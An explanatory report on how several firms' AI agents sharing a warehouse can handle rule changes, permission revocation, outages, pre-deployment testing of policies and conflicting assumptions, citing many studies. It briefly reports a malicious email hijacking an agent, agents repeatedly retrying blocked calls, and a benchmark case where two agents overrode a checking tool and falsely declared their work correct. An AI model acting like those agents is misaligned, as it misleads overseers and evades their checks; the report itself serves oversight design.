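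The 12 runs seem to be exactly those that the researchers had set to reuse the saved reference, so they show what a saved reference can do but not how often agents keep one. In a larger test, 14 models could choose versions and tools themselves, and 139 of 840 runs with a planted danger ended in the harmful result. In 78 of those 139, the harm first occurred after a call ran different code from the version selected. The researchers designed these tasks around such dangers, so the rate of harm is probably lower in ordinary work.

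The company should therefore have the policy engine calculate a hash of the rules each time it makes a decision and put it in the decision record, because a version label only shows which rules the engine was supposed to use. A simple program can then raise an alarm when the hash doesn't match version 2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested how well two small models chose repairs after faults of this kind. With ordinary logs, the chosen repair led to a useful and harmless result in 76 of 154 cases. When the models were also given records of the code that had run, the number rose to 101. A fixed rule that compared hashes and saved references, without a model, reached 100.

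### Nine pallets and a limit of eight

Suppose the building holds nine flammable pallets at 06:00 on 10 November. Firm A's agent has approval for a tenth under version 1, but the booking service hasn't yet written the reservation. The firms could handle this unfinished booking in three ways.

| | Finish under the old rule | Apply the new rule to everything at once | Recheck at the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
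| A's unfinished booking | Goes ahead | Fails | Fails, because 9 + 1 is more than 8 |
| The nine pallets inside | Stay | One has to leave | Stay until their bookings end |
| Flammable pallets in the building | 10 | 8, once someone has moved a pallet | 9, then 8 |

Letting tasks finish under the old rule protects people who planned around it. That is reasonable for a change in storage fees, but for a fire limit it has the most dangerous result. If any task that starts before 06:00 keeps the old limit, B's agent also has a reason to start several bookings at 05:59. The firms could prevent this rush by keeping the old limit only for tasks that began before the announcement on 3 November.

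Applying the new rule at once takes more than changing 10 to 8, because the rule only determines when the engine refuses a booking and has no effect on pallets already inside. To remove the ninth pallet, the firms need a separate transitional rule, such as "the owner of the flammable pallet that arrived last must remove it by 18:00 on 10 November". This rule creates a duty with a deadline, so the log has to track whether the owner fulfils it.

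Rechecking at the next action needs no transitional rule. The engine refuses A's booking, and it refuses to extend the stay of any of the nine pallets while the building is over the limit. The building stays one pallet over the limit until the first booking ends, which is six days if that happens on 16 November.

The firms would do best to combine the last two options. The engine should recheck every unfinished booking, and a transitional rule should require the ninth pallet to be removed by a date the fire brigade accepts.

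### What happens to duties that already exist

Lawyers have two terms for ending a rule. Abrogation ends the rule from a certain date and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment treats the rule as invalid from the beginning, so it can also undo those effects. Lowering the limit abrogates the old one, so the ninth pallet's owner broke no rule when the pallet arrived, even if a transitional rule now requires its removal.

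Annulment would suit a different case, in which the firms discover that somebody raised the limit from 8 to 10 without the required vote. They might decide that the higher limit was never valid and that bookings which relied on it have no basis. It would still be unfair to penalise a firm for trusting the published number. In both cases, the old decision records must stay as they are, because the engine did apply a limit of 10. The company should add the annulment as a new entry.

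The general rule and the duties it has already created also need separate treatment. Suppose version 1 requires a firm to collect its goods within 7 days after a booking ends. B's booking ended on 8 November, so B has until 15 November. If a new version shortens the period to 3 days from 10 November, B's deadline could be any of three dates:

| Treatment of B's existing duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
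| Keep the old deadline | 15 November |
| Count 3 days from the start of the new rule | 13 November |
| Count 3 days from the end of the booking | 11 November |

The last treatment can make a duty impossible to meet. If B's booking had ended on 5 November, the new deadline would be 8 November, two days before the new rule took effect, so B would be late through no fault of its own. Each new version should state which treatment applies. Otherwise B's agent may plan for the 15th while the warehouse company clears the goods on the 12th.

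### How agents cope with a failed version check

When the booking service rejects A's old approval, A's agent has to do something else. Zhang and colleagues ran two studies of this situation in *Deny Without Disabling*. Teams of two, four or eight agents worked on an action while its permission changed from "deny" to "allow" or from "allow" to "deny". Each method had 240 trials, and in 120 of them the current policy allowed the action and the task required it.

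In the first study, agents either used a saved copy of the policy or read the current policy before making a proposal. In a third arrangement, agents also read the current policy first, and their proposals then went through a version check.

| Method | Wrong actions that went ahead, out of 240 | Required actions that went ahead, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the saved policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 | 120 |
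| Reread, then pass a version check | 0 | 83 |

The saved policy gave the wrong result every time because every permission had reversed. Rereading the policy fixed almost all of the errors. Adding the version check stopped the one remaining wrong action, but it also stopped 37 required ones. The researchers' targets were at least 90% of required actions and at most 2% wrong ones. Rereading alone met both, but adding the version check reduced the share of required actions taken to 69%.

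Besides the version number, the check tested whether each proposal was correctly linked to its sources and to the exact action, and only 170 of the 240 proposals passed. The proposals included all 120 required actions, so the 37 refused actions were apparently correct but had faulty references.

The second study used a separate set of cases and tested the version check on proposals that agents had written under the old policy. The check blocked every wrong action, but none of the 120 required actions went ahead. The researchers then told the agents what was wrong and let them try once more. About 79% of the new proposals were valid for the current policy, but none passed all the checks, so still no required action went ahead. When agents worked from the current policy from the start, all 120 required actions went ahead and no wrong action did.

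A version check can therefore keep a system safe while preventing it from doing its job. The agents seem to have had more trouble with the references than with the decision. Only 72% of the successful proposals in the second study had correct references, but the errors didn't matter because no version check applied. In another of the paper's experiments, records of where information came from were complete in 69% of cases when the agents kept them and 100% when the surrounding software did. It would therefore make sense for the booking service to attach the version number and sources itself. The researchers didn't test that remedy on policy changes, though. They used models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may manage a repair more often.

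When a request in the warehouse fails the version check, the policy engine should apply version 2 to it immediately instead of refusing it outright, since it already has the request. C's cardboard booking, approved under version 1, is also acceptable under version 2 and can go ahead without further action from C's agent. A's tenth pallet fails, and the refusal should give the new limit and the current count. A's agent should then read version 2 and plan again from the beginning, because patching an old proposal failed in the study.

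### Withdrawing permission in an emergency

Sometimes the rules are fine but one agent has to stop. Suppose a malicious email hijacks B's agent, and B asks the company at 14:00 to revoke its permission to book. The booking service should apply the revocation itself when it commits a booking, without waiting for the agent to acknowledge it. It should also revoke any authority that B's agent has passed on to other agents.

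Leaving agents to handle rule changes themselves would be risky. The hardest task in the larger SkillLifeBench test involved a calendar, and agents had to switch to a read-only tool after someone withdrew a permission. They completed the task without harm in only 20 of 70 runs.

Requests that went out before the revocation are harder to deal with, especially if a reply gets lost. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the example of a refund. A payment service makes the refund, but the confirmation gets lost, and the person who started the refund then loses permission to make payments. When the software resumes, it has no record of whether the refund went through, and it no longer has permission to send the request again.

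In a log, a new request sent after a revocation can look the same as one sent before it that takes effect afterwards. The first means the control has failed, but in the second case it may have worked perfectly. For example, B's hijacked agent might have ordered a lorry at 13:59, before the revocation, and the haulier might have confirmed it at 14:03. Unless the log records both times, the 14:03 entry will look like a breach.

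Marla and Bhatnagar compared four ways of resuming after an interruption. They tested each method on 14 sequences of events with three kinds of outside service, for 42 cases per method. They then repeated the comparison on two existing platforms for resumable workflows, LangGraph and Temporal, and got the same results on both.

| Method | Completed correctly | Refused correctly | Left open as unknown | Broke a safety condition |
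|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again under the old approval | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Check current permission, then send again | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Send again with the same request number | 16 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Look up the first request and never send again | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

Checking current permission prevented all new requests after a revocation, but six duplicates still occurred because software with permission to send a request may already have sent it. Reusing the same request number prevents duplicates only with services that recognise it. Looking up the first request prevented both duplicates and new requests after a revocation, but in six cases it couldn't establish the outcome.

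The lookup worked after a revocation because the researchers kept permission to read separate from permission to act. The warehouse should do the same. When it stops B's agent from booking, B's staff or the booking service must still be able to ask the haulier what happened to the earlier order. As with an unconfirmed payment, the space should stay reserved until they find out.

The study is a set of scripted cases with one simulated refund and no language model. The authors work for Arya.ai, which sells an agent platform, and they wrote the four methods, the simulated payment service and the program that judged the results. The counts depend on the cases they chose and aren't failure rates. But the duplicates follow from the order of events, which anyone can verify by working through the refund example.

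### When a component can't be reached

If A's agent loses its connection, it can't exceed the limit, because it can't book without the booking service. The tablet at the door is a harder case, because staff can still admit pallets while it is offline, even though it may have missed a new limit or a revocation.

The company has to compare the cost of stopping with the likely cost of continuing. Continuing makes sense if

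chance that the rules or permissions have changed × harm if they have < cost of stopping

Suppose an important change happens about once in 1,000 hours, so the chance of missing one in an hour is 0.1%. The amounts below are invented.

| Action at the door | Cost of waiting an hour | Harm under an outdated rule | Harm × 0.1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit cardboard | €50 | €200 | €0.20 | Continue |
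| Admit solvent | €50 | €500,000 | €500 | Stop |
| Let a flammable pallet leave | €50 | €100 | €0.10 | Continue |

Nobody knows these figures exactly, but the decision about solvent would be the same if the harm were only a fifth as large. The longer the outage lasts, the more likely it is that a rule change has been missed, so even work with cardboard shouldn't continue forever.

An expiry time turns this into a rule the tablet can follow on its own. The company could let the tablet admit solvents for 120 seconds after it last confirmed its rule set, and cardboard for a day. If the tablet can reuse a saved decision for another 30 seconds, the old solvent rule stays in use for at most 150 seconds, however long the outage lasts. Fetching alone can't guarantee this limit, because every fetch might fail.

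The calculation assumes that outages are accidents. If the tablet kept admitting solvents under the old limit while offline, a firm that wanted a ninth space could unplug the network cable to get it. When someone can gain from an outage, stopping is the better default even if the expected harm looks small.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If the tablet expires when a lorry is half unloaded, solvent may be left in the doorway. The rules should let staff move those pallets to a safe place in the yard and then stop. If an agent that controls the ventilation loses its connection, it should keep the fans at a setting the company has approved in advance and alert the warehouse manager, who can take over by hand. The company also shouldn't revoke that agent's permission until a person or another system is ready to run the fans.

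## Testing a rule change before it takes effect

The firms can use the week between the announcement on 3 November and the start on 10 November to test version 2 of the rules, since a well-organised switch won't correct a mistake in them. In Peng and Wu's comparison, changing a budget rule took only a few lines of policy text, but even a short edit can have unintended effects.

A rule change needs two tests, because it can pass one and fail the other. The safety test checks that the new rules forbid everything the firms want forbidden. The preservation test checks that the new rules still allow every legitimate workflow, meaning a sequence of actions that an agent may need for its job.

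### A wider permission that blocks work

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example with two files called A and B (no connection with the firms). An agent has to delete each file once, and it has two permissions in this order:

1. One deletion of file B
2. One deletion of file A

For each request, the software goes down the list and uses up the first permission that fits. Suppose somebody widens permission 1 to cover "file A or file B".

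| Request | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete file A | Allowed, uses permission 2 | Allowed, uses permission 1 |
| Then delete file B | Allowed, uses permission 1 | Refused, because permission 2 covers only file A |
| Or delete file A a second time | Refused | Allowed, uses permission 2 |

The edit only added a file to a permission, but it blocks a legitimate workflow and lets the agent delete file A twice, for example after someone has restored it. Ordinary testing could easily miss both problems. The agent can still delete either file alone, or B and then A, so checks of single requests and a trial run in that order would all pass.

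Shivakumar and colleagues tested several other edits to the same two permissions. Four of their cases cover every combination of results.

| Edit | Keeps every workflow? | Allows something forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two permissions | Yes | No |
| Add a second permission for file A at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the permission for file A | No | No |
| Widen permission 1 to cover file A or B | No | Yes |

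Smarter software could unblock the workflow by using permission 2 for file A and saving permission 1 for file B. But any method that decides from past requests alone will sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose one permission covers files A and B, another covers A and C, and the agent asks to delete A. The software should use the second permission if the agent will need B next and the first if it will need C, but past requests don't determine which it will need.

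### Certifying that workflows survive

Agenra is a policy language with a checker that can certify that a change preserves workflows. The checker doesn't have to run every workflow because it uses a simulation, which pairs each state of the old permissions with a state of the new ones. Here is the pairing for the edit that adds a second permission for file A.

| Deletions so far | Old permissions left | New permissions left |
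|---|---|---|
| None | B, A | B, A, A |
| File A | B | B, A |
| File B | A | A, A |
| Both, in either order | None | A |

In every row, the new permissions allow each deletion that the old ones still allow, and that deletion leads to another row of the table. So an agent that starts in the first row can never reach a point where only the old permissions would let it continue. This holds for workflows of any length, including untested ones.

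The widened permission fails at the second row. After file A is deleted, the old list still has its permission for B, but the new list has only a permission for A. No pairing can fix that, so the checker can't certify the change.

Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two permissions that never cover the same action always preserves workflows, so these edits don't need a search for a pairing. For other edits, one program proposes a pairing and a second program, written in the proof language Lean, checks it. A mistake in the proposal therefore can't produce a false certificate.

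Shivakumar and colleagues tried the checker on 51 changes, including all 24 ways of ordering four permissions. A separate program worked out every allowed sequence to establish the right answers. The checker certified all 21 changes that preserved workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. Of those 21, 16 were the simple kinds of edit and the other five needed a pairing. In separate timing tests, a check took about a tenth of a second.

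The researchers wrote the 51 changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the checker would handle changes that companies make. They also tested one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. The checker certified the change. However, Dyad restores quota when a message fails and resets the quota after a time, and the model included neither rule. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one quota period.

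A certificate also depends on several assumptions:

- The software handles one call at a time.
- Outside services return the same results under the old and new rules.
- Each task starts with unused permissions.
- The software that translates the policy and passes calls to the tools works correctly.

The booking service can meet the first assumption by locking the count. The second is much harder to meet with several owners, because a rule change also affects the other firms' bookings, which in turn affect the count an agent reads. Suppose the building has 8 flammable pallets and the firms raise the limit from 10 to 12.

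| Request | Limit of 10 | Limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A asks for 3 spaces | Refused: 8 + 3 = 11 | Allowed: 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Firm B then asks for 2 spaces | Allowed: 8 + 2 = 10 | Refused: 11 + 2 = 13 |

B loses its two spaces under the higher limit. Agenra's method would still certify the change, because it compares only sequences in which the old rules allowed every call, and the old rules refused A's call. A certificate is good evidence that a change won't break one agent's work by itself, but it doesn't protect an owner from rivals who benefit from the same change.

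The safety test needs a list of forbidden results and a search for ways to reach them. In Agenra's main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. Raising the send quota to two preserves every workflow, so the checker certifies it, but the search then finds a way to send the report twice. Searching all workflows of up to six steps took 0.8 seconds, while searching up to eight steps took about two and a half minutes and covered 12 million states. The search is therefore practical only for short workflows. The pallet limit is simpler, and the firms can test it with a ninth pallet, which version 2 must refuse.

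### Replaying past decisions

The decision log already contains test cases. The company can run last month's proposals through version 2 and list which decisions would change, without involving the agents or moving any pallets.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a policy engine that can allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person for review. They propose running stored cases through a new rule set before activating it, and sorting the cases whose outcomes change into newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly refused. People can then inspect the effects of a change as well as its wording. In the warehouse, the newly allowed bookings matter most for safety, and the newly refused ones show which workflows the change might break.

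Cloud companies already offer replay for ordinary access permissions. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* collects access attempts from the last 90 days and replays them under both the current policy and the proposed one. The log already contains the original decisions, but some may have been made under older versions of the policy. Comparing two fresh replays isolates the effect of the proposed change.

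The simulator accepts at most 5,000 log entries, which would be enough for the warehouse but not for a busy system of agents. It also can't evaluate permissions that depend on conditions, so it couldn't test a rule like the pallet limit. And it replays only actions from the last 90 days, so if C brings in extra perfume only before Christmas, a replay in early November won't include those bookings.

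A replay of a shared limit also has to recalculate the count. Suppose the building starts with 7 flammable pallets, and the log contains the five events below. All the bookings went through under the old limit of 10.

| Event | Limit of 8, using the logged count | Limit of 8, recalculating the count |
|---|---|---|
| A books 1 | Allow: 7 + 1 = 8 | Allow: 7 + 1 = 8 |
| B books 1 | Refuse: 8 + 1 = 9 | Refuse: 8 + 1 = 9 |
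| C books 1 | Refuse: 9 + 1 = 10 | Refuse: 8 + 1 = 9 |
| One of the first 7 pallets leaves | | |
| A books 1 | Refuse: 9 + 1 = 10 | Allow: 7 + 1 = 8 |

The logged count includes pallets that version 2 would have kept out, so the first method overstates the number of refusals. *Faramesh* allows a replay to use both new rules and a new system state, which the last column requires.

### Running new rules without enforcing them

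The company can also run version 2 beside version 1 on live requests, which engineers often call shadow mode. Version 1 makes the real decisions, and the engine only logs what version 2 would have decided. Unlike a replay, shadow mode includes requests that agents are making now, with their current software.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers test a rule for AI agents before it takes effect. Its policy engine, which checks agents' tool calls from outside their code, became available to all customers in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to mark a single rule as a trial. The engine then counts how often the rule applies and how often it would have changed the decision. The second count is more useful, because a trial ban that applies only to requests another rule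 already refuses would change nothing.

The engine compares each trial rule with the rules in force, but not with other trial rules. Suppose the warehouse currently refuses all fireworks, and the firms put two rules on trial, one that allows small boxes of fireworks and one that forbids fireworks without a fire certificate. The second rule would appear to have no effect, because it would matter only once the first was in force. The firms should therefore also test version 2 as a complete set.

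A trial has the same problem with counts as a simple replay. Version 1 still decides which pallets enter, so the engine tests version 2 in a building fuller than version 2 would allow. The company could correct for this by keeping a second count of the pallets that would be in the building under version 2.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend introducing enforcement in four stages:

1. Log the proposed actions without judging them.
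2. Judge them without enforcing the result, and have people examine any disagreement with current practice.
3. Enforce the rules for actions that everyone understands well.
4. Extend enforcement once the differences and the reviewers' workload are clear.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the engine on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. It sent 30 cases to human review that two independent annotators would both have allowed, and it never allowed a case that the annotators would have stopped. The extra reviews are safe, but the researchers warn that overloaded reviewers may approve everything mechanically or bypass the check. A trial could reveal the extra workload before reviewers have to handle it. However, the four stages are advice, and the study doesn't test them in a working company.

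AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of data when a rule depends on a score threshold. That is sensible for a new storage fee, but not for a stricter fire limit, because the old, looser limit stays in force during the trial. The company should replay the log for version 2, run a trial until 10 November, and then enforce the new limit even if the trial shows that it is inconvenient. A longer trial makes more sense for a relaxed limit, because the stricter rule stays in force until the trial ends.

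### Behaviour that appears only after the change

Neither method can show how agents will respond to the new decisions. In the replay above, B's booking is refused and the replay moves on. A real agent might try again, go to another warehouse or start booking earlier. None of this is in the log, because the agent had no reason to do it under version 1.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured what agents did after refusals. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different forbidden actions because it kept repeating them. When the refusals explained what was missing, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all the models tested, explanations raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. The wording of a refusal therefore affects what agents do next, which a replay can't show.

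*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replays the same request under four policies but excludes from the comparison whatever the agent does after a refusal. Once a request has been refused under one policy but not another, the agents' next steps are no longer responses to the same situation.

Some important rule changes make no difference in a replay. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, describe a speeding fine cut from €10,000 to €5. The same journeys break the rule before and after, so a replay shows no difference, but many more drivers will decide that speeding is worth the fine. Their later paper, *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore adjusts fines while a simulated traffic system is running, using data on what the cars do and estimates of what their drivers want. The warehouse would have the same problem if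 it changed its fee for late cancellations.

The log is also a biased sample of what the firms want. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that historical replay leaves out work that the system rejected before it entered the queue, and that a new policy can change what arrives later. If B stopped asking for flammable spaces in the summer because the building was always full, the log understates how many spaces B would request under a higher limit. Agents can also change for other reasons, since *DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that their decisions depend on the model version, prompt and available tools as well as the written policy. If B switches to a new model in the same week as the rule change, last month's log describes an agent that B no longer uses.

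A better test is to run the agents again. *DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes running the same decision process against an isolated copy of the system, so that an agent can repeat a purchase decision without placing another order. Testers can then change one thing at a time, such as replacing a successful budget check with a timeout. The warehouse company could set up a copy of the booking service with version 2 in force and invite all three agents to make test bookings. This would also test how the agents behave together, which no firm can do alone. However, a firm that plans to exploit the new rule has good reason to hide this during the test, because its competitors would see it.

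The company will therefore learn some things only after enforcement begins. It can limit the damage by starting with one group of products and watching for repeated refusals and unusually early bookings. Starting with one firm would be just as easy technically, but that firm would object to being the only one under a stricter rule.

### Compatible, needing notice or breaking

The firms shouldn't need the same preparation for every change. They could agree on three classes, based on what happens to an agent that nobody has updated:

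- **Compatible:** the agent's requests work as before.
- **Needing notice:** the agent's requests are still correct in form, but the engine will refuse some that it used to allow, so owners need time to change their plans.
- **Breaking:** the agent can't make a valid request, or the service will misunderstand what it asks for, so owners have to change the software.

Dell'Anna and colleagues classify rule changes by comparing the rules themselves. A change is a relaxation if fewer courses of events violate the rules than before and no new ones do. Raising a speed limit from 15 to 20 km/h is a relaxation, because every journey that breaks the new limit would also have broken the old one. A strengthening is the reverse. Any other change is an alteration, including one that newly forbids some things and newly permits others. The widened deletion permission is an alteration, not the relaxation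 it appears to be, because it forbids deleting A and then B.

| Change | Example | Type of rule change | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed limit | 12 flammable pallets instead of 10 | Relaxation | Compatible |
| Tightened limit | 8 flammable pallets instead of 10 | Strengthening | Needing notice |
| New required field | Every booking must state the litres of liquid | Strengthening | Breaking |
| Redefined term | One "pallet" means 500 litres of liquid, not one physical pallet | Alteration | Breaking |

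The relaxed limit is compatible because no agent has to change anything. It still has to pass the safety test, which here means asking the fire brigade. The firms should also hear about it in advance, since B may lose spaces to A, as in the earlier example.

For the tightened limit, the replay gives each firm a list of its bookings that version 2 would have refused, which is much more helpful than announcing that the limit is now 8. The notice period should depend on the danger, and an urgent fire limit may allow almost none.

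Requiring the new field strengthens the rules, as the tightened limit does, but it affects software much more, because the service would refuse every booking from an agent that hasn't been updated. Replaying past bookings wouldn't help, since none of them contains the field. The company can first accept the field as optional and run the requirement as a trial rule. Once the trial has shown no refusals for a few weeks, all the active agents are supplying the field and the company can require it. An agent that books only once a year could still have its booking refused, so the company needs to warn its owner directly.

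The redefined term is the most dangerous of the four because nothing visibly fails. Suppose A's agent asks for "2 pallets", meaning two 1,000-litre tanks of solvent. Under the new definition it should have asked for 4, but the service accepts the request and counts 2. The limit then allows twice as much solvent as the firms intended. The company should give the new quantity a new name, such as "flammable units", and stop accepting the old one. An outdated agent then gets an error instead of a booking, and the firms can phase in the new name like any other required field.

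## Finding and settling conflicting assumptions

Giving a redefined quantity a new name works because the firms know its meaning has changed. But the firms can also disagree, without noticing, about something no rule defines.

Suppose firm B has booked space 14 from 17 November for a pallet of non-flammable detergent. The shared rules let an agent take any space without a current booking. They don't define when a booking stops being current, so the booking service accepts the agent's own statement about whether one is current. On the 17th, B's lorry gets stuck in traffic. B's agent assumes a booking lasts until someone cancels it, so it does nothing. A's agent assumes a booking lapses at 18:00 if the goods haven't arrived, and at 18:05 it takes space 14 for a pallet of water-based paint. Both agents have obeyed every rule, but at 20:00 both lorries reach the loading door with goods for the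 same space.

An assumption is a statement that an agent relies on without checking. Assumptions are the cause of a conflict if the conflict would disappear once every agent had the same correct facts.

| Conflict | Example | Once everyone has the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting assumptions | A and B disagree about when a booking ends | One of them looks for another space |
| Contradictory rules | B must accept disinfectant that the fire limit forbids | B still can't obey both rules |
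| Opposed goals | A and B both want the last space, and both know it is the last | Both still want it |

An order of precedence can settle contradictory rules, and a rule for sharing spaces can settle opposed goals, but conflicting assumptions need a correct answer that reaches everyone in time. In practice, these types of conflict overlap. Once B's owner learns that nobody has defined when a booking ends, B will favour whichever definition gives it the space. The firms should therefore look for such gaps before a lorry is waiting.

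### What agents make assumptions about

Sorting assumptions by subject is useful mainly because it shows where to look for the answer.

| Subject | Example | Where the answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings and units | "Booked" includes a space whose goods are late | The shared vocabulary |
| The state of the world | Space 14 is empty | The booking service or the scanner at the door |
| What another agent will do | B's agent will cancel if its lorry is late | A commitment from B's agent |
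| Who has authority | The night supervisor may release a booked space | The delegation record |
| Which rule-set version applies | Version 1 stays in force until midnight | The booking service |

According to Reid and colleagues, status flags, units and field names such as "deadline" can mean different things to different agents. A status of "booked" looks the same on A's screen and B's, even if it means something different to each.

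Shared storage can lead agents to make wrong assumptions about the state of the world. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two coding agents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test files. One agent replaced the other's files, and the second agent kept working with the wrong ones without noticing.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of an assumption about what another agent will do. One agent speeds up lookups in a price database by keeping copies of prices, and changes the existing update function to discard outdated copies. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, but together they let a customer see a price of 100 after it has dropped to 80, because the first agent's code relies on every update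 discarding the old copy, and the new function doesn't.

A wrong assumption about one subject often leads to a wrong belief about another. A's agent misunderstands what a booking is, so it believes that space 14 is free. If the warehouse corrects only the belief about space 14, the agent can make the same mistake about space 15 tomorrow.

### Comparing assumptions with guarantees

Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts often write an assume–guarantee contract for each part. The contract states what the part needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the part will do if those needs are met (the guarantee). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent's contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation details and guarantees that the agent will keep refunds within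 the authorised limit.

The warehouse could use contracts to find the disagreement about space 14 before the agents start work:

1. Each firm lists what its agent assumes and guarantees, and the company does the same for the booking service.
2. For every assumption, a program or a person looks for a guarantee from someone else that makes it true.
3. If there is no such guarantee, or if a guarantee contradicts the assumption, the owners have to settle the point.

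| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent | A booking without goods lapses at 18:00 | It takes only spaces without a current booking |
| B's agent | A booking lasts until someone cancels it | It delivers the goods or cancels |
| Booking service | Agents state correctly whether a booking is current | It shows every booking that nobody has cancelled |

Nobody guarantees that bookings lapse, so A's assumption has no support. B's has none either, because the service's guarantee covers showing B's booking but not keeping others out of the space. The comparison reveals this gap without any lorries having to move.

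Checking each agent against its own contract would not have been enough. An agent fulfils its contract if, in everything it might do, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A's assumption is false, so A's agent fulfils its contract even while it takes B's space. The contract study therefore monitors agents' tool calls and reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. In the warehouse, the report would be "assumption failed", so the firms would know to correct what A's agent relies on instead of searching the agent's code for a fault.

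Agents often depend on one another in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent assume that all the others meet their obligations while it meets its own. It restricts these obligations to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as "no agent blocks the fire exit". Circular dependence is much riskier when agents promise that something will eventually happen. If A promises to move its pallet once B has moved its own, and B promises the same in return, neither pallet moves even though both agents keep their promises.

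Contracts also help when conditions change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes tracing the contracts that depend on a payment provider's access policy when the provider changes it. If the warehouse later decides that bookings lapse at 20:00, it could list every agent whose contract assumes otherwise and warn their owners.

Contracts are standard for conventional programs that run at the same time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes contracts as an open challenge for agents built on language models, whose output can vary from run to run. An owner may guarantee in good faith that its agent will cancel unused bookings, but the agent may still fail to cancel them.

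### Recording what depends on each assumption

Contracts let the firms check assumptions in advance, but once agents are working, the firms also need to know which plans depend on a disputed assumption. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a way to record this. A TMS, or "truth maintenance system", is a program that keeps track of which conclusions to believe and why. De Kleer had worked on software for finding faults in electronic circuits, which starts by assuming that every component works. If the resulting predictions contradict each other, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

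The system labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is called a "nogood".

For the warehouse, call A's assumption *lapses* and B's assumption *lasts*. Everyone agrees on the facts that B's goods hadn't arrived by 18:00 and that nobody had cancelled. The system would work like this:

1. From *lapses*, it concludes that A can use space 14 tonight.
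2. From *lasts*, it concludes that B can use space 14 tonight.
3. A rule states that a space can't serve two firms at once, so the two conclusions contradict each other.
4. The system marks the set {*lapses*, *lasts*} as a nogood and removes it from every label.

| Conclusion | Label before step 4 | Label after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A can use space 14 tonight | {*lapses*} | {*lapses*} |
| B can use space 14 tonight | {*lasts*} | {*lasts*} |
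| Space 14 will be full tonight | {*lapses*} or {*lasts*} | {*lapses*} or {*lasts*} |
| The company will earn two rents from space 14 tonight | {*lapses*, *lasts*} | None |

Only the last conclusion needs both assumptions, so the system withdraws only that one. The company can plan for a full space whichever firm is right. Earlier systems kept a single consistent set of beliefs, so they would have had to drop one assumption immediately. De Kleer's system keeps both and can work out what follows from each until someone settles the question. If the owners decide that bookings last, the system withdraws A's claim to the space, and "space 14 will be full tonight" still stands.

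The system detects a contradiction only if somebody has written a rule like the one in step 3. It also can't determine which assumption is true. The number of possible sets doubles with every new assumption, so 30 assumptions can form more than a billion sets. De Kleer's labels avoid listing them all, but the computation can still grow exponentially in bad cases. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), which uses the method to control agents, therefore allows at most 64 basic assumptions at a time and at most six behind any one derivation.

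Language-model agents also don't write clear lists of what depends on what. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories (unrelated to the attestation format of the same name), first searches broadly for later observations that might undermine an earlier statement, then checks each one against the original text. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains doesn't, even though it is also about travel. A search like this could help build the labels, but it can miss dependencies.

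### Testing assumptions at handover and commit

The simplest method is to compare a declared assumption with the facts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) observes that current tools synchronize agents' files but not their assumptions. It proposes attaching to each action a declaration of its assumptions, what it reads, what it changes and which versions it depends on.

At 17:30, A's planning agent might tell A's transport agent to send a lorry, and attach the statement "B's booking for space 14 ends at 18:00 today". The transport agent checks this with the booking service before the lorry leaves. The service checks it again at commit, since the answer may have changed by then. Each check has three possible results:

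- **True:** the action goes on to the ordinary rule check.
- **False:** the service refuses and supplies the correct end time.
- **Unknown:** the action waits, and the service alerts the owners.

In the example, the service has a start date for B's booking but no end time, so the check returns "unknown". The warehouse shouldn't treat "unknown" as permission. The check at handover is more useful than the one at commit because A's lorry is still in A's yard then.

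The service has to apply the result itself, because agents may reject it. In one puzzle from *PARLEY* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation between agents, a checking tool reported that two grids still differed in one place. Both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the discrepancy on an error in the tool.

### How often language-model agents misread each other

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for evidence. The researchers analysed 150 records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, with strong agreement between the human annotators. They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. Their three main categories of failure are "inter-agent misalignment", poor system design and poor checking of results.

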